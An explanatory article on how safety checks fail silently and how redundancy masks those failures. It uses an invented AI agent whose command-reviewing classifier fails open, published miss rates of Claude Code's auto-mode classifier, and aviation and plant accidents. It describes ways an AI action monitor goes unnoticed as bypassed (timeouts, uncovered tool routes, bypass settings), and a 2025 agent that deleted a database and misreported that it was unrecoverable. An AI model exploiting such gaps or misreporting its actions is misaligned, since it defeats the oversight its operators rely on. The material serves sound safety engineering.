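# Silent failure of redundant safety checks on irreversible actions in automated systems

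## What it means for a safety check to fail silently

A safety check is meant to stop, delay or flag a dangerous action before it takes effect. Aircraft, chemical plants and software all depend on such checks, most of which are idle most of the time. A check fails silently when it stops working without changing the system's daily operation. People then discover the failure when they test the check, when a monitor detects the fault, or when a dangerous action goes through. Aviation and the process industries have dealt with this problem for decades, and it now also affects companies that let AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software) delete data, move money or change live systems.

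Suppose a company lets an AI agent delete unused volumes, which are virtual disks, from its cloud storage. The agent issues about forty delete commands a day. A wrong deletion could destroy live data, so the company has a second AI model, a classifier, review each command and return "allow" or "block". One Monday the classifier's service becomes overloaded and stops replying. The program that forwards the commands waits ten seconds for each reply, then writes a line to a log file and runs the command anyway. Over a week, about 280 deletions run without review. All of them are harmless, and nobody at the company notices that the reviews have stopped.

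### Why nobody notices

The classifier is meant to block dangerous deletions, and there were none that week, so a working classifier would have allowed the same 280 commands. Safety engineers use the word "demand" for an occasion when a dangerous action or condition arises and the system needs its check. Without a demand, a working check and a failed one produce the same result.

| State of the classifier | Harmless delete command | Command to delete the only copy of live data |
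|---|---|---|
| Working | The command runs | The classifier blocks the command |
| Timing out, commands pass | The command runs | The command runs and the data are gone |
| Timing out, commands stop | Nothing runs, and the agent's work halts | Nothing runs |

The top two rows do not match quite perfectly, because real classifiers sometimes block harmless commands too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real classifier of this kind, which reviews the actions of the coding agent Claude Code before they run. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a working classifier would block about one of the invented company's 280 harmless deletions, and in roughly one week out of three it would block none. A week without a block is therefore poor evidence of a fault, and the fewer harmless actions a check blocks when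 it works, the harder it is to notice when it stops working.

A failure of this kind is a latent failure, meaning that it has happened but shows no sign until a demand, a test or a monitor reveals it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, describes it as a failure "not detected or annunciated when it occurs". The line in the company's log file makes no difference unless a person or monitor reads it. The same guidance defines exposure time as the time from when an item is known to work until it is next known to work. If the company last confirmed a correct block three weeks before the overload, its exposure time is at least four weeks, even though the outage lasted one, because the company had no way of knowing that the classifier was working for the first three.

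### The three parts of a check

Every check senses a condition, decides whether it is dangerous, and acts or warns. In the example, the forwarding program senses the condition by intercepting a delete command and passing it to the classifier. The classifier decides whether the command is dangerous, and the forwarding program acts on that decision by running or refusing the command.

The overload disabled the part that decides, but losing either of the other parts would have looked the same from outside. An engineer might give the agent a new tool that deletes volumes by a route the forwarding program does not cover, so that the classifier still works but never receives the command. Or an update might change the format of the classifier's answers, so that the forwarding program no longer recognizes "block" and treats every answer as "allow". In either case, someone who checked only the classifier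 would find nothing wrong.

Many Claude Code users had written standing permissions for broad classes of commands. Anthropic has Claude Code set those permissions aside when a user turns on the classifier, because otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the classifier.

A check can be an interlock or an alarm. An interlock physically or logically prevents an action unless a condition holds. The company designed its classifier as an interlock, so that deletion required an "allow". An alarm only warns and relies on a person to act. If the classifier messaged the engineer on duty and the deletion went ahead after a short delay, it would be an alarm, and the engineer's attention would become part of the check.

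### When the check itself breaks

The company's forwarding program is fail-open, meaning it lets commands through when it gets no answer. A fail-closed design blocks them, as in the bottom row of the table, and someone would have complained about the halted work on the first morning.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, leaves this choice to a single setting. Outside services can review requested changes through what Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* calls admission webhooks, and the setting determines what happens when such a service does not reply. With "Fail", as iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* explains, the system rejects the change. With "Ignore" it accepts the change, and the policy lapses for as long as the outage lasts. Fail-open defaults are in real use: KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, the documentation of a Kubernetes add-on, gives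 "Ignore" as the default in version 2.13. A server log in Red Hat's *OpenShift 4* support note contains almost the line that the invented company overlooked. A call to a webhook ran past its ten-second limit, and the server recorded that it was "failing open". (That webhook altered requests instead of vetting them, but the mechanism is the same.)

One argument for failing closed is that it makes faults visible. Portal's *Fail-closed semantics*, from a small open-source project, argues that an operator with a fail-closed check learns of a fault "within minutes instead of months". But failing closed can also prolong an outage. The iximiuz lesson recounts one in which a dead webhook blocked every change to the system, including the changes that would have restarted the webhook. To avoid this, Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation*, a software vendor's guidance, recommends failing open for webhooks that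 apply to everything, and monitoring for changes that should have been blocked. This is sensible where an operator can reverse those changes afterwards, but it helps little when one of them has deleted a company's only copy of a database.

A design can also fall back on a different check. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, if the classifier mode is unavailable when a Claude Code session begins, the session starts in a manual mode, where a person approves most actions.

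### Out of service and imperfect

A check that is out of service is different from one that is working but misses some dangerous actions, though people often confuse the two. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a working check lets through. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

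Part of that rate came from reducing interruptions. The fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, lowered the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, and the result depends heavily on which dangerous actions the test includes. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%.

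A classifier with a miss rate of 17% is working as it did on the day of its release, so its misses don't mean that it has broken. These tests measured the classifier's answers, not how often the service fails to answer, so the invented company could have had an excellent test report on file throughout its bad week.

The two shortfalls come together in the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a check does not do its job when the system needs it. Say that the company's classifier misses 17% of dangerous commands when it works, and that its service is down for one week in ten. A dangerous command that arrives at a random moment has a 10% chance of meeting a dead service, and in the other 90% of cases a 17% chance of slipping past a live one:

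0.10 + 0.90 × 0.17 = 0.253

On average, the company would thus fail to stop about one dangerous command in four. The model's misses are scattered over the year, but during the week of the outage every dangerous command gets through, and a better model would not have prevented that.

A working check can also be out of service because someone deliberately switched it off. This is called a bypass, and it is supposed to be temporary or limited. For example, an engineer might switch the classifier off for a weekend to finish a large clean-up quickly. If nobody switches it back on, the following weeks look exactly like the week of the time-outs. Claude Code has a "bypassPermissions" setting, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments.

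### What irreversibility changes

A silent failure does little harm when the mistake it lets through is easy to undo. If the agent deletes the wrong scratch file, someone restores it, asks why the classifier let the command through, and finds the time-outs, so the missed demand serves as an accidental test. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect in time, or if undoing it would take too much money or effort. Deleting the only copy of a database is an example. With such an action, the first missed demand may cause the whole loss. The company then learns that its classifier was down from the event the classifier was there to prevent, and it can't count on small warnings beforehand.

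Reversibility is a matter of degree, and the same command can be more reversible in one situation than in another. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* makes reversibility one of the factors that determine how strong the checks on an agent should be. It classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, work in a test environment as reversible, and actions through other companies' systems as reversible under some conditions. Treating deletions as irreversible is a cautious starting point, since whether data can be recovered depends largely on the backup. If a company practices restoring a volume every month and knows that it takes three hours, it stands to lose three hours and whatever changed since the last copy. A company that has never tried a restore may find that its backup is incomplete, which is itself a latent failure. A recoverable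 deletion can also be mistaken for a permanent one. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a 2025 case in which an agent deleted a database and wrongly told its owner that it could not be restored.

Payments are harder to undo because reversing them depends on someone else. A manager at the data-security company Rubrik, which sells a tool for rolling back agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are more difficult to reverse. The recipient may return the money or may have spent it. A sent email is even harder to undo in one respect, because the sender can correct it or apologise but can't make the recipient forget what it contained. If the email contained a password, the company can change it, but it has no such remedy for a leaked list of customers.

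How quickly an action can be undone matters as much as whether it can be undone. A two-day restoration may be a nuisance for an archive but far too slow for a hospital's medication records.

### A second check, and the failures that matter most

The usual remedy for an unreliable check is redundancy, which means putting two or more checks on the same action so that one can fail without harm. Suppose the company adds a lock to the storage system that blocks the deletion of any volume still in use. During another outage of the classifier, the agent tries to delete a live volume, and the lock stops it. No data are lost, and no one asks why the command reached the lock. This is called masking: a check that still works hides the failure of another, so the company believes it has two working checks when it has only one.

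The classifier and the lock can also fail together. If they rely on the same inventory of volumes in use, an error in it can make a live volume look abandoned to both. The failure of several checks from one shared cause is called a common-cause failure. The FAA's guidance counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the aircraft maker can show that they are independent.

The eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards*, the online text of the US federal rules for transport aircraft, calls a latent failure significant if it would lead to a "hazardous or catastrophic failure condition" when combined with one or more specific other failures or events. Catastrophic means multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Hazardous covers a large reduction in safety margins, a crew too overloaded to do its tasks reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a relatively small number of people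 other than the flight crew.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added the definition to the regulations. The agency acknowledged that its earlier rules did not prevent the certification of an aircraft with a latent failure that could combine with another failure to cause a hazardous or catastrophic accident. Boeing and two trade associations asked for a different wording, but the FAA kept the wording its guidance had used since 1988.

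The definition depends on a failure's consequences, not on its likelihood or duration. A designer can therefore list such failures in advance by asking what else would have to happen for each hidden failure to lead to serious harm. The severity classes concern people in and around aircraft, so a company with data or money at stake needs its own scale, but it can ask the same question. For the invented classifier, serious harm would require only one command to delete a volume that has no other copy.

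The FAA's guidance lists "checkability", the ability to check a component's condition, as a principle of fail-safe design. A check that rarely has to act usually needs to be tested deliberately. A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal latent failures. For example, once a month an engineer sends the classifier a command it should block and confirms that "block" comes back within ten seconds. A seeded test gives the check a realistic but harmless version of a dangerous action during ordinary work. For example, the company could create a dummy volume that looks like live data and have the agent issue a command to delete it. The engineer's monthly test would have exposed the time-outs, but not a forwarding program that misreads "block". To expose that, the test command has to travel the same route as a real one.

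## How a single check stops working unnoticed

Even a simple check has many parts that can fail. This is easiest to see in industrial plants, where each part is a separate physical object. For example, a plant might pump fuel into a storage tank several times a week. An operator stops the pump when the tank is 80% full. If the operator forgets, a float switch near the top of the tank signals a controller, which closes a valve on the filling line. Engineers call this kind of automatic intervention a trip. The operators are careful, so the fuel reaches the float perhaps once in ten years. If the trip fails then, the tank overflows and the fuel may catch fire.

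### From the sensor to the valve

The float can jam in its low position. The switch then signals "not high", as a working switch would on nearly every day of those ten years. A jammed level gauge would be easier to notice, because an operator filling a tank expects the gauge's reading to rise but doesn't expect the high-level switch to change.

A correct signal can also fail to reach the controller. If a connector corrodes and the controller treats the missing signal as "not high", filling continues. A signal that does arrive can have no effect if the trip's settings prevent it from acting. For example, an engineer may have raised the limit to stop false trips during start-up, or the program may arm the trip only in a "filling" mode that a newly installed pump never reports.

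An airliner's take-off warning failed in this way at Lanzarote in 2007. The warning is meant to sound if the pilots begin a take-off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. It has to stay quiet in the air, so it needs a signal showing whether the aircraft is on the ground. Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC (2022), found that a tripped circuit breaker had left the aircraft in flight mode. The pilots took off with the flaps and slats retracted, and no warning sounded. Afterwards they had trouble finding the tripped breaker, because maintenance staff had used it so often that its white "tripped" marking had turned grey.

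A check can fail at its last step, when the controller sends the right command but the valve does not move. A contractor may have disconnected the cable, or the valve may have seized after years in the open position. The controller still looks healthy on the control-room screen, and a test that stops at the controller's output would pass.

A loss of power can disable the check without damaging it. The check works again once someone closes the breaker, so investigators may struggle to reconstruct the fault.

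Maintenance can leave a check out of service. To replace the float without interrupting a delivery, a technician may fit a jumper, a short wire that holds the signal at "not high". If the technician forgets to remove the jumper, the trip will not work, even though the float is new and the maintenance log records the replacement.

### Energise-to-trip and de-energise-to-trip

Whether a loss of power stays hidden depends on how the designer uses the current. In an energise-to-trip design, the controller closes the valve by sending it current. If the supply fails, the valve stays open and filling continues. In a de-energise-to-trip design, current holds the valve open against a spring, and the controller closes it by cutting the current. If the supply fails, the spring closes the valve, filling stops, and an operator goes to find out why.

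The same principle can cover the sensor's wiring if a steady current means "not high" and an interruption means "high". The table compares the two tank designs, the second of which uses this wiring.

| Fault | Energise-to-trip | De-energise-to-trip |
|---|---|---|
| The power supply fails | Filling continues | The valve closes |
| The cable to the valve breaks | Filling continues | The valve closes |
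| The sensor's wire breaks | Filling continues | The valve closes |
| The float jams at "not high" | Filling continues | Filling continues |
| The valve seizes open | Filling continues | Filling continues |
| A technician leaves a jumper in place | Filling continues | Filling continues |

De-energise-to-trip therefore reveals only the faults that interrupt a current. It also stops the plant at every brief loss of power, which gives staff a reason to fit jumpers to bypass the check. For some checks, a false trip is itself harmful. For example, a power cut should not cause a fire system to flood a room with extinguishing gas, so designers often make such systems energise-to-trip and add a monitor for the power supply and wiring.

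An alarm has a similar problem because a horn needs power to sound. The designer can add a separate light that comes on when the horn loses power. The airliner that crashed at Detroit in 1987 had a light that appeared to do this, according to the analysis its maker submitted for approval.

### Northwest 255

Northwest Airlines flight 255, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, crashed just after take-off from Detroit on 16 August 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gives the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist as the probable cause and the lack of power to the take-off warning as a contributing factor.

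The warning was meant to catch this omission. When a pilot pushed the throttles forward on the ground, the system checked whether the flaps, slats and stabilizer (the adjustable surface at the tail) were in their take-off settings. A horn should have sounded for a second, followed by spoken words such as "flaps" and "slats". The cockpit recording of the take-off contains no such warning.

The investigators traced the take-off warning's failure through the aircraft's two voice alarms for a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Each alarm had its own power supply inside the central warning unit, and when both worked, their voices overlapped in an echo. The recording had only one voice. The missing voice shared a power supply with the take-off warning, so that supply must have been dead. A breakdown inside the unit would have latched a fault indicator,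 but the investigators found it unlatched, so the power had been lost before it reached the unit. The aircraft's main electrical line was live and the wiring was intact. The only remaining possible cause was a circuit breaker, P-40, which the crash had damaged too badly for the investigators to determine its earlier condition.

The NTSB considered three explanations for the breaker and could not choose between them:

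- Someone may have pulled it to silence a nuisance warning, though there was no evidence that anyone had.
- A brief overload may have tripped it without the crew noticing. It was behind the captain's seat, and the first officer spent no more than two seconds checking the breaker panels there.
- It may have looked closed while a film of tarnish on its contacts blocked the current.

Press reports added support both for a mechanical fault in the breaker and for the crew having pulled it. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), based on reporting by the Detroit News, said that McDonnell Douglas had warned airlines in four letters between 1981 and 1983 that breakers of this type were mechanically unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the manufacturer wanted the NTSB to reopen the case, claiming that the same pilots might have pulled a warning breaker on another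 aircraft two days before the crash. The manufacturer had an interest in blaming the crew, and what the pilots did on one aircraft is weak evidence of what they did on another.

Northwest required a test of the warning when a new crew took over an aircraft, after an overnight stop, and in a few other cases, such as after certain maintenance work. The crew of flight 255 took over the aircraft in Minneapolis and kept it for the rest of the day, so they should have tested the warning there but did not have to repeat the test in Detroit. *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, notes that the recorder had overwritten the Minneapolis departure by the time of the crash, so it could not confirm that the crew had done the test there.

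The last sign that the supply was working came from another Northwest pilot, who rode in the cockpit from Detroit to Saginaw earlier that day and remembered hearing "flaps, flaps" while the aircraft taxied after landing. The aircraft reached Saginaw at about 18:40 and crashed at about 20:45, so if he remembered correctly, the supply failed at most a little over two hours before the crash.

### The light that did not come on

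The warning unit monitored itself and had a fail light in the cockpit. McDonnell Douglas stated in its failure analysis for FAA approval that the light would turn on if this supply lost input power. One engineer from the company and one from the FAA told investigators that this was wrong. When the investigators opened the same breaker on a similar aircraft, the light stayed off. The monitor compared each supply's input power with its output and did not treat missing output as a fault when there was no input.

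It made sense for the light to stay off when the unit had no power, because the light was originally meant to tell mechanics when to replace the unit, and a new unit would not have fixed an open breaker. But the distinction didn't help pilots, since neither a broken unit nor an unpowered one would warn them. In its *Safety Recommendation* letter to the FAA (1988), the NTSB argued that the light should come on in both cases.

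The FAA engineer also testified that the agency would have approved the system even if the analysis had been correct. He said the warning was "non-essential" because pilots had other ways to verify the flaps. But the warning matters only on flights where those other checks have already failed, as they had at Detroit. A green "ready" light for another system came on only when the slats were extended, so an unlit light could have alerted the pilots. However, the NTSB noted that the cues about flaps and slats were outside the areas pilots normally watched during take-off.

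About two weeks after the crash, McDonnell Douglas sent a telex to all operators of the type, recommending that they test the take-off warning before every departure from the gate. The NTSB supported the change but pointed out that a test at the gate cannot reveal a failure that happens during taxiing. If P-40 opened while flight 255 was taxiing, the new test would not have detected it.

### Spanair 5022

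On 20 August 2008, the same kind of accident happened at Madrid. Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82 (another name for the DC-9-82), took off with its flaps and slats retracted, and its take-off warning also did not sound. The crash killed 154 of the 172 people on board. Lacagnina (2012), summarizing the Spanish investigation, reports that the crew had abandoned an earlier departure because an external probe showed too high an air temperature. They returned to the ramp for a repair and left again after an hour's delay.

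According to the commission's list, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the pilots then did not set the flaps and slats or cross-check the lever and the indicator lights. They also skipped another check of the same settings during taxiing, and their last visual check before take-off did not really verify the position. A working warning would still have alerted them to the mistake. The commission could not reliably establish why the warning did not sound, according to its findings on the Aviation Safety Network.

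The first fault, an overheating temperature probe, may have been a sign that the take-off warning had also failed. The probe's heater should run only in the air, while the warning should work only on the ground, and one relay signalled to both systems whether the aircraft was in the air. A relay stuck in its "air" position could overheat the probe and silence the warning at the same time. *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*, a summary of the accident, reports many earlier cases in the world fleet in which a failed take-off warning occurred together with a faulty probe heater. At Madrid the mechanics opened the heater's circuit breaker, and the temperature reading fell. If the relay was the cause, this removed the visible symptom of the fault without restoring the warning.

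A test after the repair could have revealed the problem, and in 1987 the manufacturer had recommended a test before every departure. The way that recommendation spread may explain why it could be missing from a crew's checklist twenty-one years later. The manufacturer sent it by telex, as advice, to the airlines that flew the type at the time. The NTSB's 1988 report says in one place that all of them had adopted it and in another that some had. AOPA writes that the FAA later required a test before each take-off, but the NTSB's report and letter mention FAA efforts to get such tests into checklists and no requirement. Even an FAA operating rule for US airlines would not have governed a Spanish airline's domestic flights. The test therefore depended on each later operator copying it into a checklist and keeping it there through every revision.

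The problem also persisted in the United States after the 1987 crash. According to Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXIV*, the NTSB again listed a take-off warning that failed to alert the crew among the probable causes of the 1988 crash of Delta flight 1141.

### An alert that never worked

The take-off warning on flight 255 had apparently worked earlier the same evening. On most Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, the AOA Disagree alert had never worked since delivery. The aircraft has a sensor on each side that measures the angle of attack (AOA), the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The alert was supposed to appear when the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing intended it as a standard feature. Airlines could also buy an optional dial that displayed the angle itself, and fewer than one in five of the aircraft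 had one.

Staff of the US House Transportation Committee investigated the aircraft and traced the fault to a fix for a different problem. In early 2015 the supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, delivered software in which the alert worked independently of the dial, as Boeing had asked. In May, Boeing reported that the alert could appear together with a flag meaning that there was no valid sensor data, a combination that made no sense. Collins fixed this in July by making the software check that the dial was on display before showing the alert, so the alert could never appear on an aircraft without the dial. Boeing tested the fix, found that the flag problem was gone, and accepted the software, apparently without anyone at the company noticing the side effect.

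Boeing discovered the missing alert during tests in August 2017, three months after airlines had begun flying the MAX. An internal review judged that it did not affect safety, and Boeing put off the correction until a software update planned for 2020. One employee argued for a bulletin to pilots, and the company drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. Boeing told the FAA only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. By then, about 200 of the roughly 250 aircraft it had delivered lacked a working alert. The delay in telling the FAA was about fifteen months by the committee's dates, while an FAA official quoted by Reuters put it at thirteen, according to Africanews' *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert issue to FAA* (2019).

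Boeing (2019) publicly described the alert as "supplemental information only" and said that senior leaders had not known of the fault before the crash. The company said that pilots could rely on airspeed, altitude and other primary indications, and that none of their procedures depended on the alert. An FAA review board also concluded in February 2019 that the alert's absence was not an unsafe condition. Yet the FAA's acting head later told the committee that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design.

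The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics fitted a replacement sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. The crew of the next flight managed to land despite several other warnings, including a false stall warning and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The alert would have pointed more directly to the faulty sensor. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that Indonesian investigators concluded its absence kept both the crews and the maintenance technicians from diagnosing the fault. That does not establish that a working alert would have prevented the crash. The alert called for no specific action from pilots, and its main benefit might have been a better maintenance report before the crash flight.

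In August 2018, a year after Boeing's engineers found the fault in tests, it was still hidden from pilots. Lion Air's pilot manual described a working alert, so a pilot who had read it and saw no alert had reason to think that the sensors agreed.

### Worn out, switched off or never working

Latent failures in a check have three common origins, and a search that suits one may miss another. A check wears out when age, dirt or corrosion disables a part that used to work. People switch a check off when they pull a breaker or leave a jumper in place. A check never works if its designers, programmers or installers made a mistake that nobody found before it went into service. The origin is not always clear afterwards, as the three explanations for P-40 show. Tarnish would count as wear, a pulled breaker as switching off, and an overload as a sudden fault that needs the same kind of search as wear.

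Periodic tests suit wear because they limit how long a worn-out check can go unnoticed. The tester should leave the equipment as it is until the test is done. Nearly every pilot who testified about flight 255 had at some time restored a failed system by opening and closing its breaker. If a film on the breaker's contacts caused the failure, that movement may break the film. A mechanic who resets all the breakers before the test could then find a working check and never learn that it had failed. Periodic tests also suit software faults, such as an overload or an expired password, that can stop a service that worked the day before.

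A periodic test may reveal too late that someone has switched off a check, because anyone can pull a breaker an hour after a successful test. Inspecting the check's state before each use is quicker, as is keeping a list of every bypass with the name of the person responsible and the time it must end. Inspection works only if people can read the state and take the time to do so. At Lanzarote the marking on the breaker had turned grey, and at Detroit the first officer spent two seconds on the panels. Whoever finds a check switched off should also ask why, since a technician who silenced a trip because of false alarms will probably do it again.

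If a check never worked, neither its maintenance history nor failure statistics for its parts will reveal the fault, and a replacement with the same software will have it too. To find the fault, the whole function has to be tested in the configuration the customer will use, before delivery and after every change. In July 2015 Boeing could have fed two conflicting angles into the displays of an aircraft without the optional dial and looked for the alert. The fail light on flight 255 had the same kind of fault, since it had never covered a loss of input power. If McDonnell Douglas or the FAA had opened that breaker before approving the analysis, they would have seen the light stay off.

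## How redundancy hides the first failure

A working backup prevents the accident that would have exposed a failed check, so the failure can last for years. This is called masking, and it is a side effect of redundancy working as intended. If the aircraft that crashed at Detroit had carried two separate take-off warnings, one of them would probably have sounded, and the pilots would have set the flaps. But they might not have learned that the other warning had failed.

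### One failure away from a loss

The invented company uses an AI agent to delete storage volumes and has two checks on each deletion, the classifier and the lock on volumes in use. The table shows both checks over a year and omits the dangerous commands that a working classifier misses.

| Period | Classifier | Lock | Result when the agent tries to delete a live volume | Further failures needed for a loss |
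|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to February | Working | Working | The classifier blocks the command | Two |
| March to May | Timing out | Working | The lock refuses the command | One |
| From June | Timing out | Not working after an update | The command runs and the data are gone | None |

At the end of May, the company's managers can see that no data has been lost in five months. That record is accurate, but it would be the same if both checks were working.

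A record of which check stopped each command would be more useful. If the company's classifier again misses 17% of dangerous commands when it works, and its misses are independent of each other, the chance that two dangerous commands in a row both reach the lock is 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3%. Two refusals by the lock with no block by the classifier between them are therefore strong evidence that the classifier is down. But somebody has to read the lock's log, and nobody has a reason to do so when the lock prevents a loss without alerting anyone.

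If the lock fails first, the failure is even harder to notice. The classifier still blocks most dangerous commands before they reach the lock, so even a working lock would rarely refuse one, and a lack of refusals is little evidence of a fault. A failed backup can stay hidden for as long as the check in front of it keeps working.

### The accelerometer that failed in 2001

Malaysia Airlines flight 124, a Boeing 777, left Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. As it climbed through about 38,000 feet, the instruments showed it close to both its maximum speed and a stall. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot, flew by hand and landed safely back at Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the upset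 to false acceleration readings from a single unit.

The air data inertial reference unit supplies the flight computers with the aircraft's speed, attitude and acceleration. It contains six accelerometers, six gyroscopes, four processors and three power supplies, which is more of each than it needs. When a part fails, the software excludes it and uses the others. Spare parts can mask a failure in the same way as spare safety checks, though these parts help fly the aircraft and are not safety checks themselves.

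Accelerometer number 5 failed on 13 June 2001. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one gave a high false value. The software excluded it, and the unit kept working for more than four years. On 1 August 2005, accelerometer number 6 also failed. The software correctly excluded number 6 but at the same moment started using number 5's false readings again.

This happened because the unit restarted every time someone switched the aircraft's electrical power off and on. An onboard maintenance computer still held the record that number 5 had failed, but the start-up software did not read it. The manufacturer had never tested the necessary sequence, in which one accelerometer fails with a high reading, the unit restarts, and a second accelerometer fails. In four other units of the type, two accelerometers had failed without any reported false output, apparently because none had failed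 in this unusual way.

The first failure produced a maintenance message, "ADIRU internal failure", which mechanics could read on the ground. The message was latched, meaning it stayed on once triggered, so the failures of a processor in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005 added nothing to it. The crew would get a message only when a second part of the same kind failed, which on flight 124 happened about one second before the upset.

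The laboratory that examined the unit afterwards could date each failure. A mechanic with the same information in July 2005 would have found three failed parts behind one message. That information would not have revealed the software error. To find it, someone had to make one part fail, restart the unit and then make another part fail. The manufacturer included such tests when it corrected the software.

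Even a mechanic who saw the message did not have to act on it. Boeing told the investigators that airlines had to remove the unit only after the crew's message appeared, and then within three days. Airlines decided whether to remove it earlier "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". Some replaced the unit at once, while others waited. Pilots of Boeing's other aircraft types had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but 777 pilots did not, because the aircraft's redundancy was supposed to make the situation impossible. Johnson and Holloway, researchers at the University of Glasgow and NASA, later used the event to illustrate the dangers of failure masking in software.

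### The switch behind the sticking gauge

The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, protected its petrol tanks much like the invented plant with the float switch. Supervisors watched a level gauge for each tank, with three alarms set at rising levels. An independent high-level switch above these was meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an account by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, describes how both layers failed.

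At 03:05 on 11 December 2005, the gauge on Tank 912 stuck while petrol was flowing in. All three alarms used the gauge's reading, so none could sound. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and the switch that was independent of the gauge did not operate. Soon after 06:00 the vapour exploded. More than 250,000 litres had escaped, over 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

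Staff knew the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and otherwise called the maintenance contractor. According to a retrospective by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), few people saw the whole pattern because staff had given up logging the regular faults. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

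Nobody on the site understood the fault in the switch. To test the switch, a technician raised a lever that simulated a full tank. In normal use the lever had to stay horizontal, and a padlock was supposed to hold it there. The lever could also drop below horizontal, a position useful only for detecting a low level. On Tank 912, that position disabled the switch. The contractor that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off.

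The periodic test made this worse. A technician raised the lever, heard the alarm, recorded a pass and then left the lever down or free to fall. Given how the mechanism worked, the alarm would have sounded even if the lever had been down for months beforehand. IChemE notes that maintenance tests showed the switch working, while operating staff reported that it was not.

The depot had fitted the switch on 1 July 2004, so the fault had existed for at most about seventeen months. The regulators do not say when someone last left the lever unsecured, but they found that the switch was often inoperable. As long as the supervisors stopped each delivery in time, petrol did not reach the switch, so its condition made no difference.

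Someone who knew what the lever's position meant could have spotted the fault at a glance. After the explosion, *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, issued by the British safety regulator HSE, told operators to return the lever to its proper position after every test and lock it with the special padlock. The manufacturer then added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

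Comparing the expected and measured levels could have exposed the stuck gauge that night, but Tank 912 had no working alarm for a mismatch, and sources differ on why. According to JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the gauge system had this function, but staff had apparently not set it up correctly for the tank. The regulators describe such an alarm as a feature of later versions.

The regulators point out that the gauge was unreliable and the switch inoperable, so each fault made the depot more dependent on the other device. One supervisor, worried about the gauge, asked for a second high-level switch. If the contractor had installed another of the same type without its padlock, it probably would not have worked either. The supervisors' screen also showed a red emergency stop button that had never been connected, and several of them did not know this.

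### Two pods and a lucky fault

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people. A blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, sat on the seabed below. The blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut the drillpipe and close the well, was its last resort. If the preventer lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig, an automatic "deadman" system was supposed to close the ram. Either of two control pods, called blue and yellow, could close it alone. The US Chemical Safety Board found latent failures in both pods.

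In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires made the electronics behave as if the rig had already lost power and communications. The pod therefore drew on its emergency battery to monitor the hydraulic pressure. CSB's *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report*, a technical appendix, concludes that this drain began when the crew lowered the preventer to the seabed on 8 February 2010. At some point in the next 71 days, the battery became too weak to operate the valves.

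The yellow pod had an electrically operated valve with two coils, each driven by its own electronics, so that either coil could open the valve if the other failed. Someone had wired one coil backwards. Each coil still worked alone, but when both received current, their magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut. The deadman system always powered both. By chance, one coil's electronics also had a failing battery, which probably gave out in the cold water. Only the other coil then received current, so the valve opened and the ram closed.

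The ram did not seal the well, because the drillpipe had buckled out of the blades' reach. The CSB calls this the most likely sequence but does not rule out every alternative. Transocean, which operated the rig, argued that the blue pod had worked and drained its battery afterwards, but the CSB rejects this. On the CSB's account, the dead blue pod did not cause the spill but left the rig dependent on a yellow pod that worked only because one fault cancelled another. A fresh battery in the yellow pod would probably have kept the ram open.

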